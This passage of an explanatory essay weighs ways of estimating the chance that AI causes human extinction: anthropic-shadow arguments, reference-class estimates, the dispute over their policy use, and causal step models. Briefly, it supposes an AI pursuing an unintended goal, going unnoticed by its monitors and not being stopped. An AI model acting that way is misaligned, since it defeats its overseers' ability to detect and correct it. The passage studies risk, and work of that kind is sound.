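This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues do not trust historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply this reasoning to the argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. If a cosmic ray had destroyed the Earth, no one would be here to observe it.

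Evidence from elsewhere can avoid this problem. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a passing star by studying other stars in our part of the galaxy, and that estimate does not depend on the Earth having avoided such a collision.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the factor of 5.5 comes from the wrong comparison. It compares a known true rate with the number of eruptions that survivors should expect to find, but survivors know how many eruptions they have found and want to estimate the true rate. Their survival is also evidence about that rate, because they would probably not have lasted long if deadly eruptions were common.

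Suppose survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. The table compares a true rate of one eruption in every two periods with a rate of one in 11. The chance of surviving each eruption is again 10%.

| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 1 in 2 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 11 | Which rate it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower, by 281 to 1 |
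| There was exactly one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 9.9% | The higher, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | The lower, by 72 to 1 |

The argument for an anthropic shadow relies on only the second row. The evidence in both rows together supports a rate close to the one that survivors observe. Thomas adds that a Martian who had watched the Earth from a safe distance would have the same evidence about eruptions and should reach the same conclusion, even though no eruption could have prevented the Martian's existence.

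The dispute remains unresolved. Thomas concedes that the reply depends on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also rejects the effect, but its author is "extremely uncertain". *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the effect against three objections, including the claim that our existence is evidence for a world with many observers and that this evidence exactly cancels the effect.

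The dispute hardly matters for AI's own record, because few people think any past AI system could have killed everyone. It matters more for asteroids and other natural threats that forecasters compare with AI. If Thomas is right, the historical rates of these threats need no correction for the anthropic shadow.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) used reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) will cause human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and they cover extinction caused by AGI for any reason, not only by accident.

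The table gives his estimates for a 50-year period. The averages are weighted by how relevant he considered each comparison.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Current AI systems | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
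| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |

A sixth class, governments and corporations, has no extinction estimate. He used it to estimate the share of humanity's resources that AGI might control, and the results for that question ranged from 5% to 60%. People could lose control of much of the world without dying out, so the extinction figures leave out some very large accidents.

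Known extinction threats give the lowest average, about 1 in 18,500. Freitas-Groff suspects that this benchmark is too low for AI, because a system that pursues goals may be more dangerous than a threat without goals, such as an asteroid.

The highest figures come from the extinctions of large animals after humans arrived. About half of the species and 67% of the genera (groups of related species) died out. But humans are only one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing the 50% by eight gives about 6%, and dividing it by all 450 primate species gives 0.1%. He does not show exactly how he reached 1 in 6, but dividing the 67% by the four great ape genera gives almost the same figure.

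The method of averaging matters nearly as much as the choice of class. His weighted arithmetic mean across the classes is about 3.8%. The geometric mean across the same classes, which gives very small estimates more influence, is about 0.03%, less than a hundredth of that.

Estimates for current AI systems depend heavily on the tail of the distribution used. Freitas-Groff fitted several distributions to the deaths in the AI Incident Database and extrapolated to an accident that kills eight billion people. A normal distribution, which has thin tails, gave a yearly chance of zero. A heavy-tailed Pareto distribution gave between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on which victims he counted. None of the distributions passed a goodness-of-fit test, and he warns readers to be very skeptical of these results.

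### One record, counted three ways

The estimates from past inventions vary tenfold, from 0.61% to 6.33%, even though none of the inventions caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys estimate, so we can calculate from each result how many inventions he counted.

| What he counted | Estimate | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Individual inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 81 |
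| Categories of threatening inventions | 5.0% | 9 |
| Threatening inventions, estimated from the share of emerging technologies that seem threatening | 6.33% | 7 |

The whole difference comes from the number of inventions. Dividing 0.5 by 82 gives 0.61%, and dividing it by about 8 gives roughly 6.3%. His upper limits, which use a 99% version of the rule of three, imply the same three counts.

If one historian counts each new weapon separately and another groups them into a few categories, the first will therefore conclude that inventions are about ten times safer, even though both agree about what happened. Grouping makes sense if similar inventions share the same danger, as products built on one AI model do, but there is no obvious rule for how broad the groups should be.

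These extinction estimates also depend on the prior. Freitas-Groff describes them as more of an upper bound, because the Jeffreys prior starts at 50% and ignores other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. The tenfold range therefore covers only one source of uncertainty.

### Whether governments should use such estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such estimates. A reference class works for car accidents because future accidents will have causes similar to those of past ones. In their view, we can learn nothing from extinct animals and past inventions about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

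Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk from asteroids, even though nobody has seen an impact large enough to threaten humanity. The same physical process produces small and large impacts, so researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small ones. They can also use physics to estimate how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers have neither the data nor the theory to make similar estimates for AI.

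Experts disagree too widely for their judgment to make up for the missing data. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters put it close to zero.

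Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whose estimates of rare risks to trust. They calculate that it could take around 100 million forecasts to detect that someone never gives a probability below 1%. This is too pessimistic, because their method compares average scores across all forecasts, including the many that aren't about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be only 5%, so a few hundred questions can reveal a serious bias. But Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that someone who is good at forecasting rare storms or bankruptcies may still be bad at forecasting AI.

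A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty also applies to arguments against restricting AI. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that claim has no reference class either. Governments that refuse to use numbers still have to judge the risk. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $10 trillion loss, rejecting it on grounds of cost makes sense only if the chance of the loss is below 1 in 10,000.

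Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that a government cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. They favor policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. This is a defensible rule for governments, but it does not help estimate the risk. Their critic would add that a policy should also work well if the risk is high.

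### When people set precedent aside

*But AI is Different*, an anonymous 2026 essay, criticizes people who reject every historical comparison. When told that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, these people reply that superintelligent AI would be more capable and more alien. When told that a shortage of computing power limits how fast AI can improve itself, they reply that a smarter system would find a way around it.

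Each reply may be correct, but the essay objects that they all concern a future system nobody can examine, so no present evidence can count against them. It argues that this is why well-informed people can look at the same facts and put the risk at 1% or 50%. It also questions whether abstract arguments can predict the effects of an unprecedented technology when historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even though it ended long ago and left extensive archives.

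One commenter on the essay, an AI agent called Luci, replied that the same doubt applies to people who are confident in a comparison, because placing AI in a class with earlier technology panics needs as much justification as leaving it out. If neither choice is secure, the risk is very uncertain, which is no reason to dismiss it.

Another commenter argued that we have to rely on causal reasoning where history is a poor guide. Electricity, television and the internet did not automate all mental work, but this is weak evidence about whether AI will, because there is a much clearer way for AI to do it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related point against Narayanan and Kapoor's later work: a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it.

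The essay's best reply is that a convincing causal story can be wrong, as Kahneman's textbook team found. Manhattan Project scientists used physics to rule out a bomb igniting the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligent systems.

Dividing a causal argument into steps makes it easier to test. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires four steps: someone builds a sufficiently capable system, it pursues a goal nobody intended, people fail to notice in time, and they then fail to stop it. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall risk is about 6%. At 20% per step it is 0.16%, and at 80% it is 41%.

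People who accept the same causal story but disagree moderately about each step can therefore have very large disagreements about the total. But researchers can partly test some steps on existing systems, for example by checking how often a model pursues an unintended goal and how often its monitors notice. People who expect a catastrophe could answer the charge that their claims are untestable by saying in advance which results would lower their estimate, and skeptics could say which would raise theirs.
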